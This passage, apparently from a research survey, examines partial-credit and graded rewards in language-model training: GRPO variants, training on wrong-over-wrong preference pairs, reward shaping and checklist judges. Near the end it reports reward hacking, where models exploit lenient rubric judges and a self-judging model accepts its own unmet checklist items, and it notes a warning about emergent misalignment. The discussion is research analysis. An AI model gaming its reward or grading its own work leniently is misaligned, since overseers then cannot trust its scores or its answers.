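| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO | Any of 16 right, GRPO | Any of 16 right, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
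| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

CoRPO did slightly better than GRPO on the subject the model had not trained on and slightly worse on the one it had. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO overfits by reinforcing failures. The pattern fits their explanation, but the gains are at most 1.5 points and the losses are about as large. The experiment also concerns mistaken verdicts that differ in confidence, not answers that differ in distance from the truth. It gives little reason to think that reinforcing "nine planets" over "nine billion" would do harm.

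### Learning from groups without a correct answer

The opposite worry is that developers waste useful information if they ignore all-wrong groups. Feng and colleagues found a way to use these groups without a graded reward. They penalise each wrong answer according to the model's confidence in it, which they measure by the average probability of its tokens (a geometric mean, so that long answers don't count as unconfident merely for being long). In an all-wrong group, the reward for an answer with confidence c is

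reward = −(1/G) × c/(D − c)

where G is the number of answers in the group and D is twice the highest confidence in it. If one of four wrong answers has a confidence of 0.8 and the others have 0.4, the first gets −0.25 and the others about −0.083 each. Subtracting the group's mean of −0.125 gives advantages of −0.125 and about +0.042. Feng and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation in these groups, and they give them a quarter of the usual weight.

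The penalty comes from a standard statistical method. When you fit a model to predict which answers are correct, a confident mistake is stronger evidence than a hesitant one that the model needs correcting. In practice, the penalty is meant to move the model away from the wrong answers it is most likely to give, so that it tries other answers.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method reached 56.6% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for GRPO. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 72.7% to 75.3%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.6%. These figures are averages of two training runs. The method also changed the rewards in groups that contained correct answers, but separate tests showed that the changes to all-wrong groups helped by themselves.

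This is good evidence that a model can learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, but it doesn't support ranking answers by closeness, because the method doesn't measure how far an answer is from the truth. Ranking by confidence may even reverse the order. A model will usually be more confident in "nine planets" than in "nine billion", so in a group containing both, confidence reweighting would push "nine" down and "nine billion" up.

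Feng and colleagues mention several other remedies. One replaces the group mean with a running baseline, so that wrong answers get a negative advantage even when the whole group fails. Another samples more answers to hard questions in the hope of finding a correct one. A third gives fractional rewards for the sound steps in failed solutions. This comes closest to rewarding partial truth, but Feng and colleagues point out that checking individual steps takes a lot of work.

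Penalising every wrong answer can also make right answers less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how one GRPO update changed the probability of the right answers in groups of eight that contained both right and wrong ones. That probability barely rose on some questions and fell on others. This tended to happen when a wrong answer in the group was nearly correct. Such an answer shares many steps with a correct one, so penalising all of its tokens penalises those steps as well.

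Removing the penalties altogether made the right answers gain more on many questions, but it lowered average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues did better by reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most held back the right answers. But identifying those tokens requires a right answer in the same group, so their method doesn't work when every answer is wrong. A graded reward could achieve some of the same effect, since it would penalize a nearly correct answer less than a bad one.

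It is also hard to predict where the probability taken from wrong answers will go. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a single penalty shifted probability towards whatever else the model already favoured. On a hard question, that may be another wrong answer. In the paper's own tests of GRPO, penalties mainly counteracted the rewards for good answers, which may have kept the model trying alternatives. The penalties did not steadily lead the model towards the answers it eventually settled on.

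### Keeping the order without promoting a falsehood

A developer might want to penalise "nine" less than "nine billion" without reinforcing either. The table compares the remedies for a group of four wrong answers with closeness scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. It assumes a correct answer would score 1 and sets the correctness threshold at 0.5.

| Method | Advantage of the least wrong answer | Advantage of the others | Keeps the order? | Can a wrong answer get a positive advantage? |
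|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO without the division | 0.075 | −0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| Binary reward, or discarding the group | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Same penalty for every wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.5 | No | No |
| Confidence reweighting | Depends on confidence | Depends on confidence | No | Yes |
| CoRPO's baseline | −0.4 | −0.5 | Yes | No |

Only CoRPO's baseline both keeps the order and gives every wrong answer a negative advantage. It should not be used with division by the group's standard deviation, which would turn advantages of −0.4 and −0.5 into about −9.2 and −11.5. The threshold also has to be above the best score a wrong answer can get and below the score of a correct one. If it were 1, a correct answer would have an advantage of zero. DPO has no equivalent of this baseline, because its loss contains only the difference between two answers.

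But a wrong answer with a negative advantage can still become more likely, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers "nine" 49% of the time, "nine billion" 49% of the time and "eight" 2% of the time, and that it stores a separate adjustable number for each answer. A group of four answers contains "nine" twice, scored 0.1 each time, and "nine billion" twice, scored 0 each time. The table shows the probabilities after one fairly large update.

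| Answer | Before | GRPO without the division | CoRPO's baseline | Same penalty for both wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Nine | 49.0% | 53.9% | 53.8% | 48.9% |
| Nine billion | 49.0% | 44.1% | 44.1% | 48.9% |

With CoRPO's baseline, "nine" gains almost as much probability as under GRPO without the division. The update pushes both wrong answers down but pushes "nine billion" down harder, and "nine" gains most of the probability that "nine billion" loses.

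The same holds beyond this example. Bay and Yearick cite a standard result that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the answers drawn. On a question where every group's mean stays below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is always the threshold. CoRPO therefore moves the model in the same direction, averaged over many groups, as GRPO without the division. The two methods can still differ in practice, because individual updates vary and training software limits their size.

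The effect is strongest when a few wrong answers have nearly all the probability, as they may on a short factual question. When answers are long, each exact text is very unlikely, and a penalty will normally make it even less likely. But many texts can end in "nine planets", and their combined probability can rise in the same way. In the example above, "nine" would lose probability only if its score were within about 0.001 of that for "nine billion", so a developer who wanted no wrong answer to gain probability would have to treat the two mistakes as almost equally bad.

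## An experiment that trained on wrong answers only

The formulas for preference training don't determine whether a model that learns to prefer "nine planets" to "nine billion" will also answer "eight" more often. In October 2024, Yao and colleagues published an early test of this. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model of the time, on pairs of wrong answers. Its accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across four tasks and eight versions of the training data. The model is long out of date, but few later experiments have tested the idea so directly.

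### A proxy for each task

To check whether a judge had ranked two wrong answers correctly, the researchers needed to measure how wrong each one was. They used a different wrongness proxy, a computable stand-in for closeness to the truth, for each task.

| Task | What the model has to do | Wrongness proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Choose one of four ways to fill three blanks so that all the given facts hold | Share of blanks filled correctly |
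| Shortest path | Find the shortest route between two points in a network | How close the route's length is to the shortest possible |
| Biographies | Write the life of a named person | Share of claims that Wikipedia supports (FActScore) |
| Commonsense questions | Choose the best of several options | Plausibility score from Vera, a model that rates everyday statements |

The path proxy runs from 1 for the shortest route to 0 for the longest one that visits no point twice. If those routes have lengths 5 and 17, an answer of 8 scores 1 − 3/12 = 0.75 and an answer of 11 scores 0.5.

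The proxy for Knowledge Crosswords resembles Tichý's count of mistakes about the weather, and the path proxy is a distance between numbers. Vera's score is a weaker proxy because it measures how plausible an option sounds, and a plausible falsehood can be further from the truth than an implausible one.

None of these proxies would be available for a question that nobody can answer. The proxies for crosswords and paths need the true answer, the one for biographies needs a trusted source, and Vera was trained on questions with known answers. Yao and colleagues therefore used the proxies mainly to check the judges, which had to rank the answers without them.

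Yao and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from each of three models (Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and removed the correct ones. A biography counted as correct if its FActScore was above 0.9. The judges then ranked the remaining answers to each question in pairs. Developers without the true answers couldn't remove the correct ones, but they would have no reason to. Yao and colleagues did it to create the worst case, in which a model has only wrong answers to learn from.

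### How well the judges ranked the mistakes

The best judge was GPT-4o, which read five answers at a time and gave each a whole-number score from 0 to 5. The table shows how often several methods agreed with the proxies across all four tasks and all three models' answers. Guessing would agree about 50% of the time.

| Method | Agreement with the proxy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's scores, all pairs | 39.3% |
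| GPT-4o's scores, the half of pairs with the widest gaps | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o's scores, the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o compares two answers directly | 56.2% |
| The same, keeping only verdicts that survive swapping the order | 62.4% |
| Prefer the more frequent answer, widest tenth | 56.6% |
| Prefer the longer answer, widest tenth | 47.4% |

The first figure is so low because GPT-4o often gave the same score to two answers when one was more wrong than the other, and each tie counted as a failure. The 70.9% comes from discarding nine pairs in ten. The average over all the main methods and judges was 55.3%, a little better than guessing.

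The models often changed their verdicts in direct comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders for 59.8% of pairs, Llama 3 8B for 28.6% and GPT-3.5 for 12.8%.

The judges also did worse when both answers were far from the truth. When two answers on Knowledge Crosswords differed by one correct blank, GPT-4o's widest-gap scores ranked them correctly 86.7% of the time if the better answer had two correct blanks, but only 52.9% of the time if it had one. On a harder set of network problems and chess puzzles, the same method agreed with the proxy only 54.1% of the time. The rankings may therefore be least reliable for developers whose models give only bad answers, who most need wrong-over-wrong pairs.

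GPT-4o was weaker at judging its own answers. On the pairs with the widest gaps, it agreed with the proxy on 79.5% of Llama's biographies and 65.5% of GPT-3.5's, but only 58.6% of its own. Agreement was even lower for its own crosswords, at 40%, but nearly every method's result on those pairs is a multiple of 20%, which suggests there were only about five pairs.

One likely reason is that a judge can often answer the questions that a weaker model got wrong, so it can rank the mistakes by comparing them with an answer it knows. Yao and colleagues found that models that were better at a task tended to be better at judging mistakes on it, with a correlation of 0.80 for the paths but only 0.28 overall. So the 70.9% partly measures how well GPT-4o could mark a weaker model's work, which is easier than ranking answers to a question that no model can answer.

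### Accuracy, closeness and calibration after training

The researchers ran DPO on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs in each training run. The pairs came either from Llama 3 8B alone or from all three models, and the answers in each pair were ranked by GPT-4o or by the proxy itself. On the three tasks with definite right answers, the researchers also trained on right-over-wrong pairs and on an equal mix of both kinds.

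The table gives results for pairs made from Llama's own answers. "GPT-4o's order" uses the 10% of pairs with the widest score gaps. The mixture uses the proxy to order its wrong-over-wrong half. "Closeness" is the average proxy score of the answers that are still wrong. Lower calibration error is better.

| Task | Measure | Before | Wrong over wrong, GPT-4o's order | Wrong over wrong, proxy's order | Right over wrong | Mixture |
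|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | Accuracy | 55.5% | 58.4% | 57.6% | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| | Closeness | 0.466 | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.579 | 0.607 |
| | Calibration error | 0.235 | 0.315 | 0.279 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| Paths | Accuracy | 14.2% | 29.2% | 18.2% | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| | Closeness | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.760 |
| | Calibration error | 0.649 | 0.578 | 0.596 | 0.652 | 0.549 |
| Biographies | Accuracy | 2.7% | 7.5% | 10.8% | – | – |
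| | Closeness | 0.532 | 0.682 | 0.695 | – | – |
| | Calibration error | 0.576 | 0.561 | 0.440 | – | – |
| Commonsense | Accuracy | 66.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| | Closeness | 0.312 | 0.357 | 0.330 | 0.373 | 0.357 |
| | Calibration error | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.055 |

Averaged over the eight ways of building wrong-over-wrong pairs, accuracy rose by about 8 points on the paths, 5 on the biographies, 3 on the crosswords and 1 on the commonsense questions. The last two gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Each test set had only about 60 questions (38 for the paths), and the researchers used one random seed throughout.

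Correct answers were far more useful for the crosswords, where right-over-wrong training raised accuracy by 25 points. On the paths, wrong-over-wrong training did better, perhaps because Llama rarely found the shortest route, so few questions had a correct answer to train on. When the pairs included answers from the two stronger models, right-over-wrong training reached 26.8% on the paths, much closer to the 30.3% for wrong-over-wrong pairs ranked by GPT-4o.

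The closeness figures can mislead because they leave out every answer that has become correct. Suppose a model's wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and training turns only the best one into a correct answer. The average then falls from 0.7 to 0.6, although no answer got worse. The average can also rise without any of the remaining wrong answers improving, if the worst ones become correct.

The researchers tried the path-trained models on a new task, which was to find the maximum flow through a network. The average closeness of wrong answers rose from 0.11 to about 0.30, but accuracy rose only from 6.9% to about 8%. On HellaSwag, a set of commonsense questions unlike those used in training, average accuracy fell by about a percentage point.

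### Did closeness cause the gains?

Gains were hardly larger with more accurate rankings, although they should have been if the models improved by learning to prefer answers nearer the truth. Across the tasks and methods, the correlation between a ranking's accuracy and the gain in correct answers was 0.002, and the correlation with the gain in closeness was 0.26. The biographies were an exception, with a clear positive relationship for both gains.

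The problem is clearest with the paths. GPT-4o's order agreed with the proxy on 65.2% of Llama's widest-gap pairs, so about 65 of every 100 pairs favoured the closer answer and 35 the further one, a net of 30. The proxy's own order favours the closer answer in all 100. Yet accuracy rose by 15 points with GPT-4o's order and by 4 points with the proxy's.

The two sets contained different pairs, which may be part of the explanation. GPT-4o's set contained only pairs it scored far apart, while the proxy's also included pairs of answers that were almost equally wrong. GPT-4o's scores also took the reasoning into account, while the path proxy measured only the final route. GPT-4o may have scored an answer with sound steps and one slip above an answer that came close to the right length by luck. Training on that ranking could well teach a model more about finding paths, even though the ranking would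 count as an error under the proxy.

The ranking of the wrong answers may have mattered very little, and the model may instead have learned how to lay out or finish an answer. Yao and colleagues list the model as the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no training in following instructions and so had much to learn about both.

However, the same training failed on two question sets for which the researchers had no proxy for how wrong an answer was. Accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, was 56.6% before training and between 54.8% and 56.5% after it. On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, it was 10.5% before and between 6.8% and 10.8% after. If practice with the format were enough to raise accuracy, it might have done so here too. But these question sets are also closer to the cases the method is meant for, where it is hard to tell which of two wrong answers is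 less wrong.

The method was also fragile when the researchers replaced DPO with other training algorithms. They tried four on the paths, without tuning them. One collapsed in all six trials, another collapsed in four, and the other two left the model worse than before.

Training on the same pairs with the order reversed, and again with the order chosen at random, would have helped to separate these explanations. If random order produced the same gains, closeness could not be their cause. If the proxy's order beat random order, closeness would explain some of the gains. Another test could use pairs that are equally close to the truth but differ in the quality of their reasoning. Yao and colleagues ran none of these tests, although each would have required only another 4,000 pairs and a small model.

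### Reversing the preferences

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites the wrong-over-wrong results as part of its motivation and supplies some of the missing controls. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what the model would write itself.

The first test of this idea used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a new heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

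So the order of the pairs can matter a great deal, and a model can go far beyond the better answer in each pair. For headings, going further in the same direction always counts as better. But if a question has only one right answer, such as eight, a model that learned from "nine" and "nine billion" to give smaller numbers could overshoot and answer three.

The effect was much smaller for answer quality in general. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2. In a larger experiment, they trained another 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a model half that size. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly higher than the 63.0 it reached with a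 standard dataset whose answers came from much stronger models.

This is good evidence that weak answers can be useful, but weak answers are not always wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model solves 78% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so many of the preferred answers must have been correct. Bigger differences helped only up to a point, and preferring a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made the trained model worse.

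Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers usually works in a simple setting, where a model sorts points into two classes. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. For example, if each point has more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student that is 80% accurate.

However, the proof doesn't cover wrong-over-wrong pairs. With only two classes, one teacher is right whenever the two disagree. When both are wrong, they give the same label and the update is zero. The student therefore learns only from pairs that contain a correct answer.

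### A direct test on mathematics

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to repeating the original experiment. They had Nemotron-4B produce both correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, then trained the larger Nemotron-8B on each of the four kinds of pair: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right.

All four kinds of pair improved the model's accuracy in mathematics. Right-over-wrong pairs raised it the most, from about 71.1% to about 73.0%, and wrong-over-wrong pairs the least, to about 71.9%. Training the model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones worked slightly better than wrong-over-wrong training.

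Lee and colleagues describe sorting the solutions only by correctness, so closeness seems to have played no part in which of two wrong solutions the model was trained to prefer. If so, their wrong-over-wrong run resembles the random-order control, and it suggests that preference training on mathematics can produce a gain of about one point without any ranking by closeness. That result can't explain a 15-point gain on shortest paths, which involved a different model with much more room to improve.

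On science questions outside the training data, accuracy was 57.3% after right-over-wrong training, 57.1% after wrong-over-wrong, 56.7% after right-over-right and 56.6% after wrong-over-right. The two best results came from pairs whose rejected answer was wrong. This might mean that learning what to avoid carries over better than learning what to imitate, though all four results are within one percentage point of each other.

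These results seem to conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that reversed preferences did harm, but the two experiments used different kinds of pairs. Reversing a preference between a stronger and a weaker model's answers teaches the student to write like the weaker model. When both solutions come from the same model, the wrong one may be as well reasoned as the right one, apart from a slip near the end.

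Lee and colleagues next examined the reasoning directly. A judge rated solutions on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the one before, whether the arithmetic was right, and whether the solution kept to the facts in the problem. The researchers then trained only on the pairs with the largest difference in one quality. Choosing pairs by how well the steps followed from each other gave the most consistent results, and training on 5,000 chosen pairs worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500. That fits the idea that GPT-4o's ranking of the path answers worked because GPT-4o read the steps.

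### Imitating wrong answers

Some models improve by imitating wrong answers, without any ranking. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 30.7% to 43.8% after it learned to reproduce a weaker model's reasoning on problems the weaker model got wrong. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 50.3% after training on wrong solutions only and 53.5% after training on correct ones only. *Shape of Thought* (2025) finds that a model can learn more from a stronger model's reasoning that ends in wrong answers than from correct solutions written by people.

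The wrong solutions in these experiments probably helped because most of their steps were useful, and this didn't require anyone to know how far the final answers were from the truth. Useful steps could also explain some of the gains from wrong-over-wrong pairs, since DPO shows the model worked solutions too.

Other results are less encouraging. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions, then tested it on questions that measure social bias. The model did much worse when trained only on reasoning that led to wrong answers than when trained on reasoning that led to correct answers, or on both.

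Training on wrong answers may affect more than accuracy. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate datasets that were between 10% and 90% correct. They warn that incorrect data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model begins to give harmful or deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to its training. This may be less likely with wrong-over-wrong pairs, because they give the model a comparison rather than a text to copy. But Yao and colleagues measured only closeness, accuracy and calibration, so their experiment could not have detected emergent misalignment.

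## When partial credit leads to the right answer and when it leads away

Suppose developers score a model's answer to the planets question as 1 minus a tenth of its error. A policy that always answers "nine" earns 0.9. One that answers "eight" half the time and "thirteen" the other half earns 0.75 on average, so this graded reward favours the policy that is never right. A binary reward would favour the second policy, because it gives the first 0 and the second 0.5 on average.

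Each preference suits some tasks. A caterer who cooks for nine guests when eight come wastes one meal, while a caterer who follows the second policy wastes 2.5 on average. When larger mistakes do more harm, as they do here, developers should want the model that always says "nine". But a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. The binary preference is right for such tasks, especially if users can check the answers. They can then rerun the second policy until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average, whereas the first policy will never succeed.

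So far we have compared finished models. The reward also affects which model the training produces, and a reward that ranks finished models badly could still be the fastest way to train a good one.

### When a mediocre answer attracts the model

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, distinguish the true reward, which captures what developers want, from the proxy reward they train on. A reward error is any difference between the two. If only "eight" has value, partial credit for "nine" is an error. Shang and colleagues sort errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward, whereas the usual measures of a proxy count every error as a fault.

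| Reward error | Effect on learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The output's reward is wrong but below the model's starting average | Usually none, unless the output is the best one | Training makes the output less likely anyway |
| The output's reward is wrong, but the model almost never gives that output | Almost none | Rare outputs have little influence on the update |
| A mediocre output gets too little, and the model gives it more often than the best one | Can speed learning up | The model doesn't settle on the mediocre output |
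| A bad output gets more than the best one | Can ruin the model | The model learns to give the bad output |
| A bad output gets a middling reward, and the model gives it more often than the best one | Can slow learning down | The model settles on the bad output for a while |

The third row is the surprising one. To see why, suppose again that the model stores a separate adjustable number for each output. Training changes that number at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the model's average reward. The table below gives the starting probabilities in one of the paper's simulations. The last two columns show the initial rates, first with the true rewards and then with the mediocre output's reward cut to −1.

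| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Rate with true rewards | Rate after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad outputs | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the number for the mediocre output grows eight times as fast as the number for the best one, because the model gives the mediocre output ten times as often. The best output's probability falls at first. Once nearly every attempt is mediocre, the attempts' rewards hardly differ, so the model learns little and keeps giving mediocre outputs for a long time. After the cut, only the best output's number grows, and the model learns to give that output without first settling on the mediocre one.

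Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The mediocre output must also be more likely than the best one and have a reward above the model's starting average. The proof also assumes that changing the probability of one output has no direct effect on the others, which is false of real language models.

Relaxing that assumption changes the result. If the mediocre and best outputs are similar enough, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and rewarding the mediocre output need not keep the model from reaching the best one. If they are extremely similar, the model may need the partial credit to reach the best output. If making one more likely makes the other less likely, the model may never reach the best output.

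When a reward is based on closeness, the distance between a false answer and the true one matters less than whether the same reasoning produces both. A model that counts the planets correctly and then adds Pluto has done most of the work needed to answer "eight". A model that memorised "nine" from an old textbook hasn't done that work, and rewarding it will mostly strengthen the memory. Both answers are off by one, so a reward based on the final number is the same for both models.

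### One constraint or both

Shang and colleagues also tried partial credit on real language models. They took 4,000 prompts and added the same two constraints to each. In one version, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO, drawing 96 answers to each prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

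When the model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. The binary reward taught it both in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the model learned neither, because success depended on drawing enough fully correct answers by chance. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. The same pattern appeared in two other small models.

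For some other pairs of constraints, though, the model quickly learned both with partial credit even though one was much easier at the start, and the binary reward sometimes failed on those pairs. Starting success rates are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which reward will work. The case for a binary reward is strongest when the model already gives some fully correct answers but gives partly correct ones much more often. If it gives almost no fully correct answers, it rarely earns the binary reward and has little to learn from.

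The theory may also help explain why Yao and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a judge ranked wrong answers and how much the trained model improved. Shang and colleagues trained a model with each of 13 reward models and treated another reward model as the ground truth. In one set of runs, the two least accurate reward models picked the best answer 73.8% and 74.0% of the time. One produced the largest improvement of all 13, and the other made the model worse, though the size of that second effect varied greatly between runs. Ignoring misrankings that the theory classes as harmless usually made it easier to predict which reward model would work, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 in the main experiments.

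### Checklists and questions with several parts

Partial credit is most attractive when a task has many requirements and a strict grader would almost always return zero. *Soft-SVeRL* has a language model turn each prompt into a checklist in advance. A judge then answers yes or no to each item, and the reward is the share of yes answers. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Exact rule-based checks, which are not available for most tasks, gave 88.9%.

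The gain came partly from rewarding partial success and partly from the checklist making the judge's task easier. The smaller of two judges recognised only 48% of fully correct answers when it assessed them whole, but 87% of the individual requirements that an answer had met. Training with that judge reached 84.2% with checklists and 80.8% with a single verdict on each answer. With the larger judge, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%.

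The paper calls the cost of partial credit the relaxation gap. An answer that meets two of three requirements gets 2/3 from an accurate checklist and 0 from a strict grader, so the gap is 2/3. For an answer that fails overall, the checklist gives a more accurate update than a single verdict if

(1 − q′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

Here Δ is the relaxation gap and K is the number of items. The judge rejects failed answers with probability q and unmet items with probability q′, and α′ is q′ plus the probability of accepting a met item, minus 1. "Accurate" means close to the update that a perfect strict grader would give. The formula assumes that the judge's errors on different items are independent.

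For the smaller judge, q is 0.662, q′ is 0.717 and α′ is 0.590, so the right side is 0.34. With a three-item checklist, the left side is 0.31 for an answer that meets one item and 0.54 for an answer that meets two. The checklist therefore helps only with the worse answer. For the better answer, the squared term alone is 0.46, and a longer checklist would not reduce it if the share of met items stayed the same. Partial credit is thus most biased for near misses, the answers that a closeness reward is meant to encourage.

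*StructVRM* (2025) applies partial credit to science exam questions with several parts. A trained judge marks each part right or wrong, and the reward is the average, so a model that solves three parts out of four gets 0.75 instead of 0. The judge's marks matched those of human experts 96.8% of the time. On a new set of science questions, the full method scored 79.2, compared with 76.7 without this judge and 75.5 without any reinforcement learning. About 2.1 of the 2.6 points that the judge added came from free-form questions, many of which have several parts, and the rest came from multiple-choice questions. But the comparison removed the whole judge, which also recognises correct answers in unusual wording, so some of the gain may not come from partial credit.

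Averaging over parts also has the weakness that Shang and colleagues found with two constraints. If three parts of a question are easy and the fourth is hard, a model can score 0.75 every time and have little chance to learn the fourth.

### Reward shaping

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs have long added small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved when it is safe to do so. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following bonus for each move from s to the next situation s′:

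bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards, which is 1 if they count in full. A bonus of this form never changes which policy is best, but a bonus of any other form will change it in some tasks.

The bonuses are safe because they cancel out. Suppose the correct answer is "eight", a model can revise its draft before submitting it, and γ is 1. The potential is the draft's closeness to the truth, which is 0.6 for "twelve" and 0.9 for "nine". It is 0 before there is a draft and again after submission. The model gains 0.6 for writing "twelve" and 0.3 for changing it to "nine", then loses 0.9 when it submits, for a total of 0. If it had changed "nine" to "eight" before submitting, the bonuses would still have added up to 0, and it would have kept only the ordinary reward for a correct answer. The bonuses therefore encourage good revisions without rewarding a wrong submission.

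A closeness reward on the final answer leaves out the deduction at the end, so the model keeps 0.9 for submitting "nine". This is why always being slightly wrong can beat being right half the time. If the model answers in a single step, the only bonus that meets the condition is the same for every answer, and GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group mean.

Breaking the condition does no harm when the model knows the answer, because "eight" earns the most under either reward. When the model is uncertain, the answer with the highest expected reward can depend on which reward is used, as in the earlier example with 1, 7 and 8.

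Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Shang and colleagues point out that a change to the reward can preserve the order of all policies and still slow training, while a change that alters the order can be harmless or even helpful.

### Higher scores without better answers

A model may also find ways to raise its partial score without getting closer to a correct answer. Researchers call this reward hacking when the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

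*VLM-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to find objects in images and draw boxes around them. When the researchers rewarded it with a standard detection score, it learned to draw far too many boxes, which made its benchmark results worse. Adding a second reward that discouraged the extra boxes largely solved the problem.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in long medical and scientific answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubric scores from a single judge. At regular intervals, three stronger AI models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With a weak judge, all three rejected 39% of these criteria early in medical training and 65% by the end. In science, the rejection rate rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, the rejection rate was between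 15% and 28% and did not rise over time.

The most common kind of false credit, 36% of the total, went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. For example, a criterion might require both a drug and its dose, and the judge might give full credit to an answer that names only the drug. Training then rewards the model for giving an incomplete answer.

Using a stronger judge wasn't enough. After medical training with that judge, the three AI models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

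The rubrics probably contributed to this result. About 90% of their weight went to things that an answer should contain, and only about 9% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The simpler definition of truthlikeness that attracted Popper, which counts only true consequences, has a similar weakness, because a false theory can rank higher by adding another falsehood. The evidence is limited because the evaluators were also AI models and the researchers did not test whether changing the weights would help.

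A model that judges its own answers can also raise its reward by accepting more checklist items, whether or not the answers meet them. When *Soft-SVeRL* used one model to answer and to judge without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Training the judging role on labelled examples, and penalising it for accepting items in failed answers, prevented the collapse and raised the score to 77.0%.

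A faulty judge doesn't always lead to hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a small neural network with a reward that accepted some wrong answers. Throughout the recorded period, acceptance rose and correctness fell from one starting point, while both rose from another, even though the network gave some of the wrongly accepted answers from the start. A short trial can therefore look safe just because of where the model started.

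### Keeping a gap below the right answer

The simplest remedy is to limit the credit for wrong answers. *Soft-SVeRL* includes a version of this remedy that gives an answer 1 if it meets every requirement and otherwise multiplies its partial score by a chosen factor. The table applies such a factor to the policy that always answers "nine", and to two policies that are sometimes right and otherwise miss by five.

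| Factor for wrong answers | Always "nine" | Right half the time | Right one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
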